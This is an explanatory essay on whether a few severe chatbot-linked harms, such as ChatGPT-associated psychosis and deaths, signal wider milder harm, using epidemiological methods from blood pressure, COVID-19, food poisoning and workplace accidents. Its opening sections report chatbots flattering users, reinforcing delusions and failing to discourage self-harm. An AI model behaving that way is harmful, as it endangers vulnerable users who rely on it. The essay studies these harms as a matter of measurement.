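# Rare severe cases as leading indicators of widespread harm from AI

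## The question, and the terms it needs

When a new product harms people, the gravest outcomes usually come to light first. A death or a serious crash leads to a police file, a hospital record or a news story, while a small loss of judgement leaves no such record. Epidemiologists, accident investigators and drug regulators have long had to ask what a few severe cases indicate about everyone else who used the same product. Since 2025 the same question has come up about AI systems, especially chatbots. A *severe case* is a single incident of grave harm, such as a death, a psychotic episode or a serious crash. A *milder harm* is a lesser harm of the same kind, such as a false belief that a chatbot has reinforced, and it may affect many people.

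By late November 2025, the New York Times had found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot. Nine went to hospital and three died, according to a passage quoted in the digest item *‘ChatGPT Psychosis’* (Information for Practice, 2025). Raicu notes in *About Chatbot Psychosis* that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had recently put the number of weekly users at 800 million. The rate of known crises was therefore about one for every 16 million weekly users.

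*Delusions and Harms Associated With AI Chatbot Use* (Morrin, Soundararajan and colleagues, 2026) analysed a later, larger collection of 185 accounts that people sent to a support group's website between August 2025 and February 2026. Clinicians judged that 102 of them described delusions, and four reported a suicide. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes one such episode in a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became manic and convinced that he had a way to predict the stock market that would protect Europe from American tariffs. He went into a psychiatric ward and later recovered.

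People draw two different conclusions from numbers like these, often together. One is that there are more severe cases than have been reported. Danish researchers found 38 cases in the health records of nearly 54,000 psychiatric patients and, as Neuroscience News reported, said the real number was probably much higher. The other is that severe cases point to milder harm among many more people: if 50 people lost touch with reality, perhaps a million others have had a bad idea confirmed. Better counting of severe cases would help test the first conclusion, but it would not settle the second, since there could be 5,000 unreported breakdowns and no effect on anyone else. The second depends on how harm spreads through a population.

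### From reports to severe cases

A simple identity governs the first inference:

**reports = exposure × harm per unit of exposure × reporting probability**

*Exposure* is the amount of opportunity for harm, counted in users, conversations or miles, and is the denominator of a rate. *Reporting probability* is the chance that a harm that happened is recorded. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) and *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens* (Abraham, Chen and colleagues, 2026), two papers from the same research group, both start from the observation that a raw count of AI incidents mixes these three factors.

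Suppose a chatbot has 10 million users in its first year, 20 in every million suffer a severe episode, and one episode in twenty is reported. That gives 200 episodes and 10 reports. The next year there are 100 reports. The table shows four ways the number of reports could have risen from 10 to 100.

| | Users | Severe cases per million users | Severe cases | Reporting probability | Reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
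| First year | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 5% | 10 |
| Ten times the use | 100 million | 20 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Ten times the harm per user | 10 million | 200 | 2,000 | 5% | 100 |
| Ten times the reporting | 10 million | 20 | 200 | 50% | 100 |
| A mixture | 50 million | 10 | 500 | 20% | 100 |

The last row is probably the most realistic, and the most awkward to describe. Reports have gone up tenfold even though the risk to each user has halved. The number of people harmed has still risen from 200 to 500, so the product is safer for each user but does more harm in total.

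The count of potential cases has risen about tenfold. *The Psychogenic Machine* (Au Yeung, Dalmasso and colleagues, 2025) reports that an earlier review by Morrin and colleagues found 17 in the media, and the later collection has 185. Dividing one by the other doesn't show how harm per user changed, because both the reporting probability and exposure changed between the counts. The reporting probability changed completely, since the 17 came from journalists and the 185 from a web form open to anyone. Exposure grew as ChatGPT's weekly users went from 300 million in January 2025 to 900 million in February 2026. They have since passed 1.2 billion, according to a Bloomberg report relayed in DoNews' *ChatGPT AI 周活用户超 12 亿，付费用户超过 1 亿*.

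The timing of the cases has the same problem. Most of the dates that the 185 accounts give for the onset of harm fall between April and September 2025. Morrin and colleagues say this may only reflect growing use. They also point out that OpenAI acknowledged in April 2025 that an update had made its model too flattering, which would change the harm per use. A third possibility is that the survey mostly reached people whose trouble was recent, because its responses start in August 2025.

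Sometimes an analyst can estimate the factors separately. Mengesha and colleagues studied conversations in which American users sought support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm, and estimated how often the chatbot encouraged them or failed to discourage them. They estimated 2.4 million such failures in 2024 and 4 million in 2025, about 1.7 times as many. But the number of conversations tripled, from 4 million to 12 million, so the share that went wrong fell from 60% to 33%. Over the same two years, matching entries in the AI Incident Database, a public collection built largely from news reports, rose sixfold, from two to twelve, even though harm per conversation fell by nearly half. The estimates are rough because they apply OpenAI's percentages to every other company's chatbot.

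A single entry in such a database can cover many people, so the number of entries is not a count of harms. For example, the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1253* covers OpenAI's estimate that hundreds of thousands of users a week show signs of mania, psychosis, suicidal thinking or emotional dependence.

The choice of denominator matters too. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.07% of weekly users and 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania. The rate for the same traffic is therefore seven times as high when counted by user as when counted by message. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) asks drug companies that estimate their denominator to explain in detail why they chose it and how they made the estimate (Genetic Engineering & Biotechnology News, 2005).

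The FDA also considers it helpful to know the *background rate*, which is how often the harm happens to people whether or not they use the product. Chatbots have so many users that even a rare illness would affect many of them by coincidence. Suppose, for illustration, that an illness strikes one person in 10,000 every year. Among 900 million users, it would strike 90,000 a year, or about 250 a day, even if chatbots had no effect. That daily figure is higher than the total of 185 accounts. If chatbots raised the rate by a tenth, they would cause 9,000 additional cases a year, and nobody could tell these from the other 90,000 by examining cases individually.

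The "harm per unit of exposure" in the identity is the sum of the background rate, which the product doesn't cause, and whatever the product adds to it. Reporting affects how much of the background harm is counted, because a coincidental breakdown enters the record only if a relative or a doctor connects it with the chatbot, and press coverage makes people more likely to make that connection.

OpenAI's 0.07% is the share of users who show possible signs of mental illness in a given week, whether or not ChatGPT caused them. Applied to 800 million users, it comes to 560,000 people a week, a number that alarms people who see it without context. OpenAI notes that mental distress exists in every society, and that when a condition is this rare, even an accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones.

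Reports can supply a *signal*, a pattern that justifies investigation but does not prove a cause. The term comes from drug safety. In *Signal management*, the European Medicines Agency describes a signal as information about an adverse event that a medicine may have caused and that needs further investigation, and it warns that a signal does not directly mean that the medicine was responsible. Morrin and colleagues claim only that their 185 accounts are a signal in this sense.

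### From severe cases to milder harm

Suppose now that we know the true number of severe cases. We might then estimate how many people have suffered something milder by multiplying that number by a *severity ratio*, the number of milder harms for each severe one. With 500 severe cases and a ratio of 1,000 to 1, the estimate would be half a million people.

The ratio usually comes from another product or an earlier period, and it may not hold in the new setting. If the number of severe cases and the ratio could each be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction, their errors could multiply and make the answer wrong by a factor of a hundred. The ratio can also change when something affects only the severe harms or only the milder ones. For example, better crisis care might halve the deaths without reducing milder harms.

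Whether a ratio carries over depends on why the severe cases happened, and there are three rival explanations of a cluster.

In the *whole-population shift* explanation, the system moves everyone slightly toward harm, so more people suffer severe harm. A chatbot that flatters all its users might leave most of them slightly too sure of themselves and a few deluded. If this explanation is right, milder harm should also rise among ordinary users, including people with no known weakness.

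The *susceptible subgroup* explanation is that the system harms a small vulnerable group and leaves others almost unaffected, as peanuts do. Altman gave this explanation when he wrote that there can be serious problems for "a very small percentage of users in mentally fragile states". If it is correct, milder harm will also be largely confined to that group.

A *reporting artefact* is a rise in reports caused by attention or wider use, not by more harm per use. If a rise is an artefact, the true rates of both milder harm and severe cases should be unchanged. A source that does not depend on attention, such as a systematic search of hospital records, should show no change in these rates.

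A second invented example shows how much the three can differ. A product has a million users. Each year, 20 of them suffer severe harm and 20,000 suffer milder harm. Five of the severe cases are reported in the first year, and the following year there are ten reports from the same number of users.

| | Reports | Severe cases | Milder harms | Milder harms per severe case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 5 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 |
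| Whole-population shift | 10 | 40 | 29,000 | 725 |
| Susceptible subgroup | 10 | 40 | 20,200 | 505 |
| Reporting artefact | 10 | 20 | 20,000 | 1,000 |

The figure of 29,000 is based on the assumption that harm follows a bell curve and the whole curve shifts, while the 20,200 includes a guess of 200 for what a small subgroup might add. The last three rows have identical reports but different numbers of people with milder harms. A shift adds 9,000 people, a subgroup adds 200, and an artefact adds none. Even under a shift, the old ratio of 1,000 milder harms to each severe case gives an overestimate, because 40 severe cases would suggest 40,000 milder harms rather than 29,000.

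Looking at who the severe cases were helps less than one might expect in choosing between shift and subgroup. If a system moves everyone a little closer to a breakdown, the people who have one will mostly be those who were already close, so a run of patients with earlier illness fits both explanations. A patient like Østergaard's, with no such history, doesn't rule out a subgroup either, because there may be a vulnerability that doctors have not yet learned to recognise. Better evidence would show whether ordinary users who did not break down are worse off, on some milder measure, than similar people who do not use the system, or than they were before the product changed. The explanations can also be true together, since a system might shift everyone slightly, harm one group badly and attract a burst of press attention at the same time.

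### Earlier in time, or only seen first

A *leading indicator* is an observation that reliably changes before the thing one wants to know, or is seen before it. The difference affects how much harm can be prevented. If severe reactions appear within weeks of a change to a product while milder harm builds up over years, a company that acts on the severe cases can prevent most of the milder harm. If both kinds build up together and only severe cases leave a record, the severe cases are seen first, but much of the milder harm has already happened by the time anyone counts them.

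There is good reason to expect severe cases of harm from AI to be seen first. *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice* (2026), a study of 1,331 AI incidents involving children, notes that incident records favour acute, legally visible and alarming events. Slow harms such as growing dependence rarely produce an event that anyone could report.

It is less clear that severe cases come first. Some may come later, when a mild false belief hardens over months of conversation. In the accounts that Morrin and colleagues studied, the median length of chatbot use, where known, was 12 months. The early history of the ChatGPT cases also counts against a simple "severe first" order, because researchers already had evidence about milder harm when the first alarming messages arrived. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025), in *What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality*, report that OpenAI's leaders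 began receiving strange emails in March 2025 from people who believed that ChatGPT was revealing the mysteries of the universe to them. That month, researchers from OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology published a survey of more than 4,000 users and a month-long study of 981 people, both begun the previous autumn. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may not have been the cause, since unhappy people may talk to chatbots more.

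The severe cases changed the response. The safety researchers had suggested nudging people in very long sessions to take a break, but some colleagues thought the study was too small and not rigorous enough. Hill and Valentino-DeVries write that no one acted on the idea until months later, after reports of how badly some users had fared.

The two explanations call for different remedies. If the whole population has shifted, the product needs to change for everyone, for instance by training the default model to flatter less, even though most users will never notice that anything was wrong. If only a subgroup is susceptible, the remedy is targeted protection, which means finding the people at risk and treating their conversations differently. Targeted protection would miss nearly all the harm from a population-wide shift, while changing the product for everyone might take something useful away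 from users who don't have the problem. In October 2025 OpenAI announced measures of both kinds, saying it had retrained its default model and begun sending sensitive conversations to safer models. Doing both is reasonable for a company that does not know which explanation is true, but it also makes it harder to tell from any later fall in severe cases which explanation was right.

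## Blood pressure and alcohol: how extreme cases follow the average

The question of whether severe cases come from a shift in the whole population or from a susceptible subgroup is much older than chatbots. Geoffrey Rose, a British epidemiologist, thought people with high blood pressure were the upper end of a range that included everybody, and that their number depended on where the whole range lay. He argued for years that medicine was too ready to treat sick people as a separate group, as doctors did when they asked only whether or not a patient had high blood pressure.

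Rose and Day (1990), in *The population mean predicts the number of deviant individuals*, tested this idea on samples of adults from 52 populations in 32 countries, using data from Intersalt, an international study of blood pressure. In each population, they calculated the average for each of four measures and the share of people at or above a cut-off for that measure. They called these people "deviant", in the statistical sense of being far out in the tail of a distribution. They then calculated how strongly the average correlated with the share of deviant people across populations.

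| Measure | Cut-off for an extreme value | Correlation between the average and the share of extreme people |
|---|---|---|
| Blood pressure | 140 mm Hg | 0.85 |
| Body mass index (weight in kilograms divided by the square of height in metres) | 30 | 0.94 |
| Alcohol | 300 ml a week | 0.97 |
| Sodium | 250 mmol a day | 0.78 |

These correlations are very high for data on human behaviour and health. Squaring them gives the share of the variation between populations that is associated with the average, which is 94% for heavy drinking, 72% for high blood pressure and 61% for high sodium intake.

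Rose and Day concluded that distributions of this kind "move up and down as a whole". In a country with many heavy drinkers, moderate drinkers also drink more than those elsewhere. Rose's explanation, quoted in *Association between population mean and distribution of deviance in demographic surveys* (Razak, Subramanian and colleagues, 2018), was that some forces in a population pull its members together while others push them apart. The balance between them keeps the spread fairly stable while the average moves. Rose therefore argued that a country should try to lower everyone's blood pressure a little, as well as treating the people with the highest readings.

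If the same were true of some harm from a product, a rise in severe cases would be evidence that ordinary users were worse off too. However, Rose and Day tested whether the average predicts the extremes. Inferring the average from a cluster of deaths is the reverse, and it only works if nothing except a higher average could have produced the cluster.

### Harm below the threshold for a diagnosis

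Rose also argued that much of the harm falls on people whom doctors never count as cases. In *Mental disorder and the strategies of prevention*, Rose (1993) drew on an American survey of depression and social disability, and suggested that as much as three-quarters of the disability related to depression may occur in people whose scores are too low for a diagnosis.

Suppose that in a town of 1,000 people, 50 have diagnosable depression and lose 20 days a year each to it, while another 300 have what Rose called "a touch of depression" and lose 10 days each. The 50 lose 1,000 days in total. The 300 lose 3,000, or three-quarters of all the days lost, even though none of them is very ill.

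The estimate comes from a single survey, which its author presented at a conference in 1985. It also depends on the threshold for depression, since a stricter definition would leave more of the disability below it. Because the estimate describes how disability was distributed at one time, it doesn't show that milder harm grows whenever severe harm does, and we can't use it alone to estimate new milder harm from a count of new severe cases. It does give a reason to look for milder harm, because the total could be large even if each person's share is small.

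### The same severe cases from two different causes

Suppose that some kind of harm follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. The standard deviation (SD) measures its spread, and about two-thirds of people lie within one SD of the average. Suppose also that we count anyone more than 3 SD above the average as a severe case, and anyone between 2 and 3 SD above it as having a milder harm. A population of a million would then have 1,350 severe cases and 21,400 milder harms.

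The share of people above a cut-off *c* is

**share above *c* = 1 − Φ((*c* − *μ*) / *σ*)**

where *μ* is the average, *σ* is the SD, and Φ gives the proportion of a standard bell curve that lies below a given point.

Suppose a new product moves everyone up by 0.143 SD. On an IQ scale, where the SD is 15 points, this is about two points, which hardly anyone would notice in themselves. The severe cut-off is then 2.857 SD above the new average instead of 3, so the share of severe cases rises from 0.135% to 1 − Φ(2.857), or 0.214%, an increase of 58%.

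The product could instead leave 99.5% of people unchanged and push the other 0.5% up by 2 SD, the equivalent of 30 IQ points. The severe cut-off is then only 1 SD above that group's new average, so 15.9% of them exceed it. The severe share of the whole population is 0.995 × 0.135% + 0.005 × 15.9%, which is again 0.214%.

| People per million | Before | Everyone moves by 0.143 SD | 0.5% of people move by 2 SD |
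|---|---|---|---|
| Above 3 SD | 1,350 | 2,140 (+58%) | 2,140 (+58%) |
| Above 2 SD | 22,750 | 31,660 (+39%) | 25,140 (+10.5%) |
| Above 1 SD | 158,660 | 195,720 (+23%) | 162,070 (+2%) |
| Change in the average | – | 0.143 SD | 0.01 SD |

Even a complete count of severe cases could not distinguish these two scenarios, but a count of milder harms could. The shift adds about 8,100 milder harms, or ten for every additional severe case, while the subgroup adds about 1,600, or two for every additional severe case. At the even lower threshold of 1 SD, the shift puts 37,000 more people above the threshold, while the subgroup has almost no visible effect.

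The subgroup example also shows why knowing who the severe cases were helps so little. Vulnerable people have nearly 120 times the risk of everyone else, but they make up only 37% of the severe cases because there are so few of them. The other 63% would have been severe cases even without the product. Rose often pointed out that many people at small risk can produce more cases than a few people at high risk.

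A shift in the average also takes far fewer people to detect than a rise in severe cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 0.143 SD shift in the average at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher would need to survey about 770 people before the product arrived and 770 afterwards. Detecting the rise in the severe share equally reliably would take about 44,000 people each time. If the smaller survey found no shift, that would be evidence against a change across the whole population, but almost no evidence against a change confined to a subgroup, which would move the average only one-fourteenth as much. Usually, however, nobody has done the survey before the product arrives, so there is nothing to compare the later one with.

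Many real cases would probably fall between the two examples. If the product moved 5% of people by 0.88 SD, severe cases would rise by the same 58%, and the number of people above 2 SD would rise by 24%. So the test is more useful for estimating how widely a harm extends than for getting a yes or no answer.

### How much of the correlation is arithmetic

Petr Skrabanek, a doctor at Trinity College Dublin and a fierce critic of public health campaigns, thought the link between average drinking and alcoholism was hardly worth reporting. In *The Death of Humane Medicine and the Rise of Coercive Healthism* (1994), he compared it to proving that grass is greener where the climate is wet. He thought its main use was to give governments an excuse to tax everyone's drinks. He added that moderate drinkers might lose a health benefit, because studies at the time linked drinking with fewer deaths from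 heart disease, although other researchers disputed that drinking was the reason.

The political complaint is irrelevant to whether the correlation is informative, but the charge of triviality matters and is partly right. Arithmetic alone can produce a correlation like Rose and Day's in two ways.

The average can correlate with the share of extreme people simply because it includes them. Imagine a set of villages in which moderate drinkers have exactly 100 ml of alcohol a week and heavy drinkers have 500 ml. The average is 140 ml in a village where 10% of people drink heavily and 180 ml in one where 20% do. Across such villages, the correlation between the average and the share of heavy drinkers would be 1, although moderate drinkers behave identically everywhere and nothing has moved "as a whole". The correlation alone would look like the best possible evidence for Rose, even though the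 villages differ only in the size of the heavy-drinking subgroup.

Rose and Day knew about this problem and, as Razak and colleagues describe, also compared the share of extreme people with the average of everyone else. In the imaginary villages, the average of everyone else is always 100 ml, so this comparison would show no correlation. Razak and colleagues ran a similar check on body mass index, using surveys of 524,380 women in 65 low- and middle-income countries. The correlations weakened when they left out the extreme people, but obesity still followed the average more closely than underweight did.

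The other arithmetical effect comes from the formula. If every population has a bell curve with the same *σ*, only the average can change the share above a fixed cut-off, so the two must be very highly correlated. The informative finding is that the spread was similar enough across populations to produce this correlation. That did not have to be true, because a country could have had a low average and many heavy drinkers if most people there drank nothing and a minority drank a lot. Skrabanek's comparison with wet grass leaves out this possibility.

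A high correlation between the average and the number of extreme cases does not show that the spread stayed constant. Penman and Johnson (2006), in *The Changing Shape of the Body Mass Index Distribution Curve*, pointed out that skewed distributions, which have a long tail on one side, can produce the same correlation. If the upper tail gets longer, the average and the number of extreme cases both rise, while people at the lower end hardly change. In their example, Mississippi between 1990 and 2003, the correlation between average body mass index and obesity was 0.93, almost identical to Rose and Day's 0.94, but the distribution had become more and more skewed. They also objected that Rose had compared different countries and then assumed that a single country would change over time in the same way.

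I think this is the most damaging criticism for anyone who wants to apply Rose's result to a new product, since that always means comparing one population before and after the product's release.

### When the spread changes

Body weight is the clearest exception to Rose's rule, and Rose had noticed that it fitted poorly. Razak, Corsi and Subramanian (2013), in *Change in the Body Mass Index Distribution for Women*, looked at surveys from 37 low- and middle-income countries. As the average rose, the spread widened, because heavier women gained weight faster than lighter ones. Razak, Davey Smith and Subramanian (2016), in *The Idea of Uniform Change*, questioned whether public health should keep Rose's assumption that a change in the average means the same change for everyone.

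In the later study of 65 countries, the share of obese women was 4.2 percentage points higher for each additional unit of average body mass index, but the share of severely thin women was only 0.32 points lower. The correlation between the average and obesity was still 0.97. Razak and colleagues note that severe thinness had not declined in more than a decade in 60% of the countries. Rising obesity in those countries did not mean that people with too little to eat were also getting heavier.

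A wider spread can also be mistaken for either of the two explanations in the table above. If the SD grows by 5% and the average stays the same, the number of people above 3 SD again rises by 58%, and the number above 2 SD rises by 25%, which is almost the same as the effect of moving 5% of people by 0.88 SD. To tell these explanations apart, a researcher would need the whole curve, including its lower end, where a wider spread would also put more people.

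The spread matters more when the harm is rarer. With a cut-off 4 SD above the average, a 5% wider spread raises the number of cases by 120%, while the 0.143 SD shift raises it by 81%. Rose and Day's cut-offs were much closer to the average. About a quarter of men and a fifth of women worldwide had high blood pressure in 2015, whereas the known ChatGPT crises numbered one for every 16 million weekly users. A rule that works for a condition affecting a fifth of adults may not hold for harms this rare.

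There is some direct evidence that the link between the average and the extremes weakens for the most severe cases. In 2021, the NCD Risk Factor Collaboration, a worldwide network of health researchers, published *Heterogeneous contributions of change in population distribution of body mass index*, which used data on 187 million people to try to separate shifts in the average from changes in the shape of the distribution. Shifts in the average explained most of the change in underweight and obesity between 1985 and 2016, but less of the change in severe obesity.

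The same analysis mostly supports Rose on blood pressure. The collaboration's 2018 study, *Contributions of mean and shape of blood pressure distribution to worldwide trends*, covered 88.6 million people over three decades, which largely answers the objection that Rose had only compared countries. In most groups where high blood pressure became less common, a falling average accounted for at least half of the improvement. Where it became more common, a rising average accounted for all of the increase.

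There were exceptions, such as men in sub-Saharan Africa, whose average blood pressure rose while the share with high blood pressure fell slightly. Treatment can have this effect because drugs lower only the highest readings. A fall in severe cases may therefore give false reassurance about the typical person. For example, better crisis care could reduce deaths among chatbot users even if the typical user were no better off.

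Researchers who study teenage drinking have had a similar argument. When average drinking among young people falls, the heaviest drinkers may cut down too, as Rose would expect ("collectivity"), or they may keep drinking as much while others cut down ("polarisation"). Under polarisation, hospital admissions for alcohol could stay level or even rise as the typical teenager drinks less, and a doctor in an emergency department would get the wrong impression of the trend.

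### Mental health scores

Rose believed that mental health, like blood pressure and alcohol consumption, belonged on a scale. Anderson, Huppert and Rose (1993), in *Normality, deviance and minor psychiatric morbidity in the community*, tested this idea in a random sample of 6,317 people who had answered the General Health Questionnaire, which screens for common psychological distress. They divided the sample into groups and compared each group's average score with the share of its members above the threshold for a probable disorder. The two were closely correlated, and the distributions again seemed to shift as a whole. Rose gave a correlation of 0.92 across regions of the United Kingdom.

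Another example is dementia, which a study of older people found to be about a third more common in New York than in London. Rose attributed this to a difference across the whole range of cognitive performance, and thought it was a mistake to ask only why more New Yorkers had dementia.

These results make a whole-population shift in mental health plausible, but they have the same weaknesses as the original correlations. They compare groups at one time rather than following a population as something new arrives, and the correlation between a group's average and the share of its members above a threshold is partly arithmetic.

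It is also uncertain how far they apply to the most severe cases. The questionnaire measures common distress, and Rose claimed the pattern as established in psychiatry only for alcohol intake, dementia and these questionnaire scores. He suggested that it might extend to depression and aggression, but did not list psychosis. Comparing the middle of the range with the top assumes that the two differ only in degree. That is obviously true of blood pressure, but it is less obvious that a person who has become slightly too sure of a bad idea has a mild form of what afflicts a person with a fixed delusion. If these are different conditions, a survey of mild overconfidence could show no change while delusions became more common, or the reverse.

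For chatbots, a test of this kind requires measuring ordinary use at several levels of severity. Researchers have begun taking such measurements from conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, but a single set could not show whether the curve had moved.

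## Infections and workplace accidents: ratios of severe to mild

In early 2020, the first sign of COVID-19 in a new place was sometimes a death. Epidemiologists could estimate from that death that hundreds of other people there had probably caught the virus, most with milder illness. Safety managers have drawn a similar link between serious and minor accidents at work since the 1930s, but researchers still dispute whether it holds.

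### Estimating infections from deaths

Suppose a virus kills 1% of the people who catch it. One death implies about 100 infections around the time when the person who died caught the virus. If death takes three weeks and infections double every 5.5 days, the total doubles 3.8 times in between, which multiplies it by 14. By the day of the death, there would be about 1,400 infections. Epidemiologists call this method back-calculation:

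**infections now = (deaths ÷ fatality rate) × 2^(delay ÷ doubling time)**

In *Inferring the number of COVID-19 cases from recently reported deaths*, Jombart, van Zandvoort and colleagues (2020) simulated 25,000 epidemics for each of several sets of assumptions. When 2% of patients died and each patient infected two others, the median was 276 cases on the day of the first death, but the middle 95% of simulations ranged from 5 to 5,694.

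Much of that range comes from chance. With a fatality rate of 1%, the first person to die could easily be the third to catch the virus or the three-hundredth. Counting more deaths reduces this error, and with 100 deaths, chance would typically put the estimate off by only about 10%. But counting more deaths doesn't correct an error in the assumed fatality rate. If the true rate is 0.5% and the analyst uses 1%, the estimate will be half what it should be.

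The estimate also depends on the assumed delay from first symptoms to death. Jombart and colleagues assumed an average of 15 days, while *Estimating the cumulative incidence of COVID-19 in the United States* used 20.2 days. If infections double every 5.5 days, the longer delay nearly doubles the estimate.

Jombart and colleagues compared their estimates with official counts for 4 March 2020. Their median estimate was 1,294 cases for Italy, which had reported 2,037, and 592 for France, which had reported 190. Official counts were a poor standard at that time. Brännström, Sjödin and Rocklöv (2022), in *A Method for Estimating the Number of Infections*, also estimated infections from deaths, and found that there were probably at least ten times as many unreported infections as reported cases in March 2020. An estimate that matched the official count may therefore have been much too low.

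The fatality rate also has to be the one for the group in which the deaths occurred. If a virus kills one in ten infected nursing home residents and one in 10,000 infected students, a death among the residents implies about ten infections in that group, while a death among the students implies about 10,000.

### Multipliers for food poisoning

Food poisoning rarely kills, so American health officials usually estimate total illnesses from laboratory-confirmed cases instead of deaths. An illness enters their records only if the patient sees a doctor and gives a sample, and a laboratory then looks for the right germ, finds it and reports it. Most illnesses go unrecorded because one of these steps doesn't happen, just as most drug reactions go unreported.

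Scallan, Hoekstra and colleagues (2011), in *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States*, estimated how many cases are missed at each step between illness and laboratory confirmation. In surveys of the general population, 18% of people who had diarrhoea without blood had seen a doctor, and 19% of those had given a stool sample, so about one illness in 29 led to a sample. For bloody diarrhoea the figures were 35% and 36%, or about one illness in eight. They then adjusted for laboratories that did not test for a particular germ and for tests that missed it.

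For salmonella, these steps gave a multiplier of 29.3, so the 41,930 confirmed cases a year implied an estimated 1.23 million illnesses. About 1.03 million of those came from food eaten in the United States, and the researchers thought there was a 90% chance that the true number of these foodborne illnesses was between 645,000 and 1.68 million. Across all the germs, the multipliers for missed diagnoses ranged from 1.1 to 143. They were lowest for illnesses so serious that nearly everyone who has them sees a doctor.

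Some of the inputs were informed guesses. For most germs, for example, the researchers doubled the number of recorded deaths to allow for those doctors had missed.

These corrections greatly lower the severity ratio. About one in 200 patients with confirmed salmonella died, but the corrected estimate was 378 deaths among 1.03 million illnesses, or one in 2,700. The ratio in the records was too high by a factor of nearly 14 because severe illnesses are much more likely to be recorded. AI incident databases also overrepresent severe events, but nobody has measured by how much.

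Norovirus, a stomach bug, caused 5.5 million of the 9.4 million illnesses, the most of any germ in the study. There was no routine count of confirmed norovirus cases to multiply, so the researchers started from a survey of how many people had had a stomach illness, rather than from severe cases, and attributed 11% of those illnesses to norovirus.

### When a ratio can be trusted

For a count of severe cases to give a good estimate of milder ones, both need to have the same cause. The estimates by Scallan and colleagues show how much this matters:

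| Germ | Illnesses a year | Deaths a year | Illnesses per death |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio vulnificus* (found in seafood) | 96 | 36 | 3 |
| Listeria | 1,591 | 255 | 6 |
| Salmonella | 1,027,561 | 378 | 2,700 |
| Norovirus | 5,461,731 | 149 | 37,000 |
| All 31 germs | 9,388,075 | 1,351 | 7,000 |

One death from food poisoning could therefore correspond to three illnesses or 37,000, depending on the germ. The overall average of 7,000 illnesses per death isn't close to the figure for any of the four germs in the table.

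The ratio also has to come from data independent of the reports it will be used to correct. For food poisoning, the population surveys provided such data by asking people about their illnesses whether or not they had seen a doctor.

Finally, the ratio has to be stable, or researchers have to measure it again when conditions change. *Foodborne Illness Acquired in the United States* (Scallan Walter, Cui and colleagues, 2025) updated the estimates to 2019. For one group of harmful *E. coli* strains, confirmed cases had risen from 1,579 to 15,648 a year, but the multiplier had fallen from 107 to 43, probably in large part because laboratories had adopted tests that found more of the infections. The new multiplier gives about 670,000 illnesses from all sources; the old one would have given 1.7 million. For campylobacter, another common cause of food poisoning, the multiplier rose from 30 to 53.

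Ratios also differ between places. Researchers have used infections in Swedish travellers to estimate how many cases occur in European countries for each one reported. According to *Food safety challenges and One Health within Europe*, there were 47 cases of campylobacter for each reported case in the European Union, but 40,000 in Bulgaria. These estimates are very uncertain, but even if the Bulgarian figure were ten times too high, the European average would be far too low to use there.

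### Heinrich's triangle

In *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931), Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, proposed that for every accident that caused a major injury, 29 caused minor injuries and 300 caused none. Safety managers usually draw this ratio as a triangle with the major injury at the top.

*Quality indicators for ICU* calls Heinrich's ratio "only an estimate" and reports that Frank Bird, another American safety specialist, analysed 1,753,498 accidents in the 1960s. *How Metaphors of Organizational Accidents and Their Graphical Representations Can Guide* gives Bird's ratio as one major injury to 10 minor injuries, 30 near misses and 600 unsafe acts. Heinrich's and Bird's triangles, the two best known, therefore differ by a factor of three in the number of minor injuries per major one.

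Heinrich's original data no longer exist, so nobody can check them. The totals people now quote look too tidy to be counts. *Sand casting safety assessment for foundry enterprises* gives 550,000 accidents, of which 1,666 caused major injuries and 48,334 minor ones. That makes exactly 50,000 injuries and 500,000 accidents without injury, and 1,666 is 50,000 divided by 30, rounded down. Someone probably calculated at least some of these numbers from the ratio.

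The same study used the triangle to infer mild events from a severe one. It found only one explosion accident in sand casting in China since 2001, and assumed that there had also been 29 hidden accidents with minor injuries and 300 without injury. But a ratio for industrial accidents in general is weak evidence about explosions, which may injure a much larger share of the people nearby.

Heinrich's followers claim that the ratio of minor to major accidents is regular, and that both kinds have the same causes, so preventing the minor ones will also prevent the major ones. These claims need separate tests because either could be true without the other. A factory might have a steady ratio of cut fingers to forklift deaths because it always has the same number of knives and forklifts. Wet floors might cause both bruises and deaths, but in proportions that depend on how old the workers are.

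A regular ratio of severe to mild cases is enough to estimate milder harm from severe cases as long as conditions stay the same. If severe and mild cases share causes, there is also reason to expect the ratio to hold when conditions change.

### Do minor accidents go with deaths?

*Examining Factors that Influence the Existence of Heinrich's Safety Triangle* (Yorio and Moore, 2018) tested whether a mine with more injuries or near misses in one year was more likely to have a death in the next. It used government records on 27,446 American mines from 2000 to 2012, which included 668 cases of a mine having at least one death in a year.

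| One more of these in the previous year | Multiplies the odds of a fatal year by | After adjusting for hours worked and the other incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Permanently disabling injury | 6.63 | 1.37 |
| Injury with lost or restricted working days | 1.10 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Lesser reportable injury | 1.19 | 1.01 (not significant) |
| Reportable near miss | 1.08 | 1.02 |

The effects shrink after the adjustment largely because people work more hours at big mines, so more injuries and more deaths happen there. Mines that had a death averaged 5.48 injuries with lost or restricted days in the previous year, compared with 0.53 at other mines. This tenfold difference fell to about twofold when injuries were counted per hour worked.

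The remaining twofold difference still supports some inference from severe injuries to mild ones. If a miner dies, it's reasonable to guess that other miners there had been getting hurt about twice as often as miners elsewhere. But that is a much weaker conclusion than that there were 29 minor injuries for every major one.

Yorio and Moore got a neater triangle when they grouped mines by the total working days lost to injuries. After adjusting for hours worked, mines that had lost more than 100 days had 2.69 times the odds of a death in the following year, and mines that had lost 17 to 100 days had 1.75 times the odds. However, the researchers chose these groups after trying several, which tends to make a pattern look cleaner than it is. They concluded that the data did not support a fixed ratio and that the triangle's existence depended on how one defined severity.

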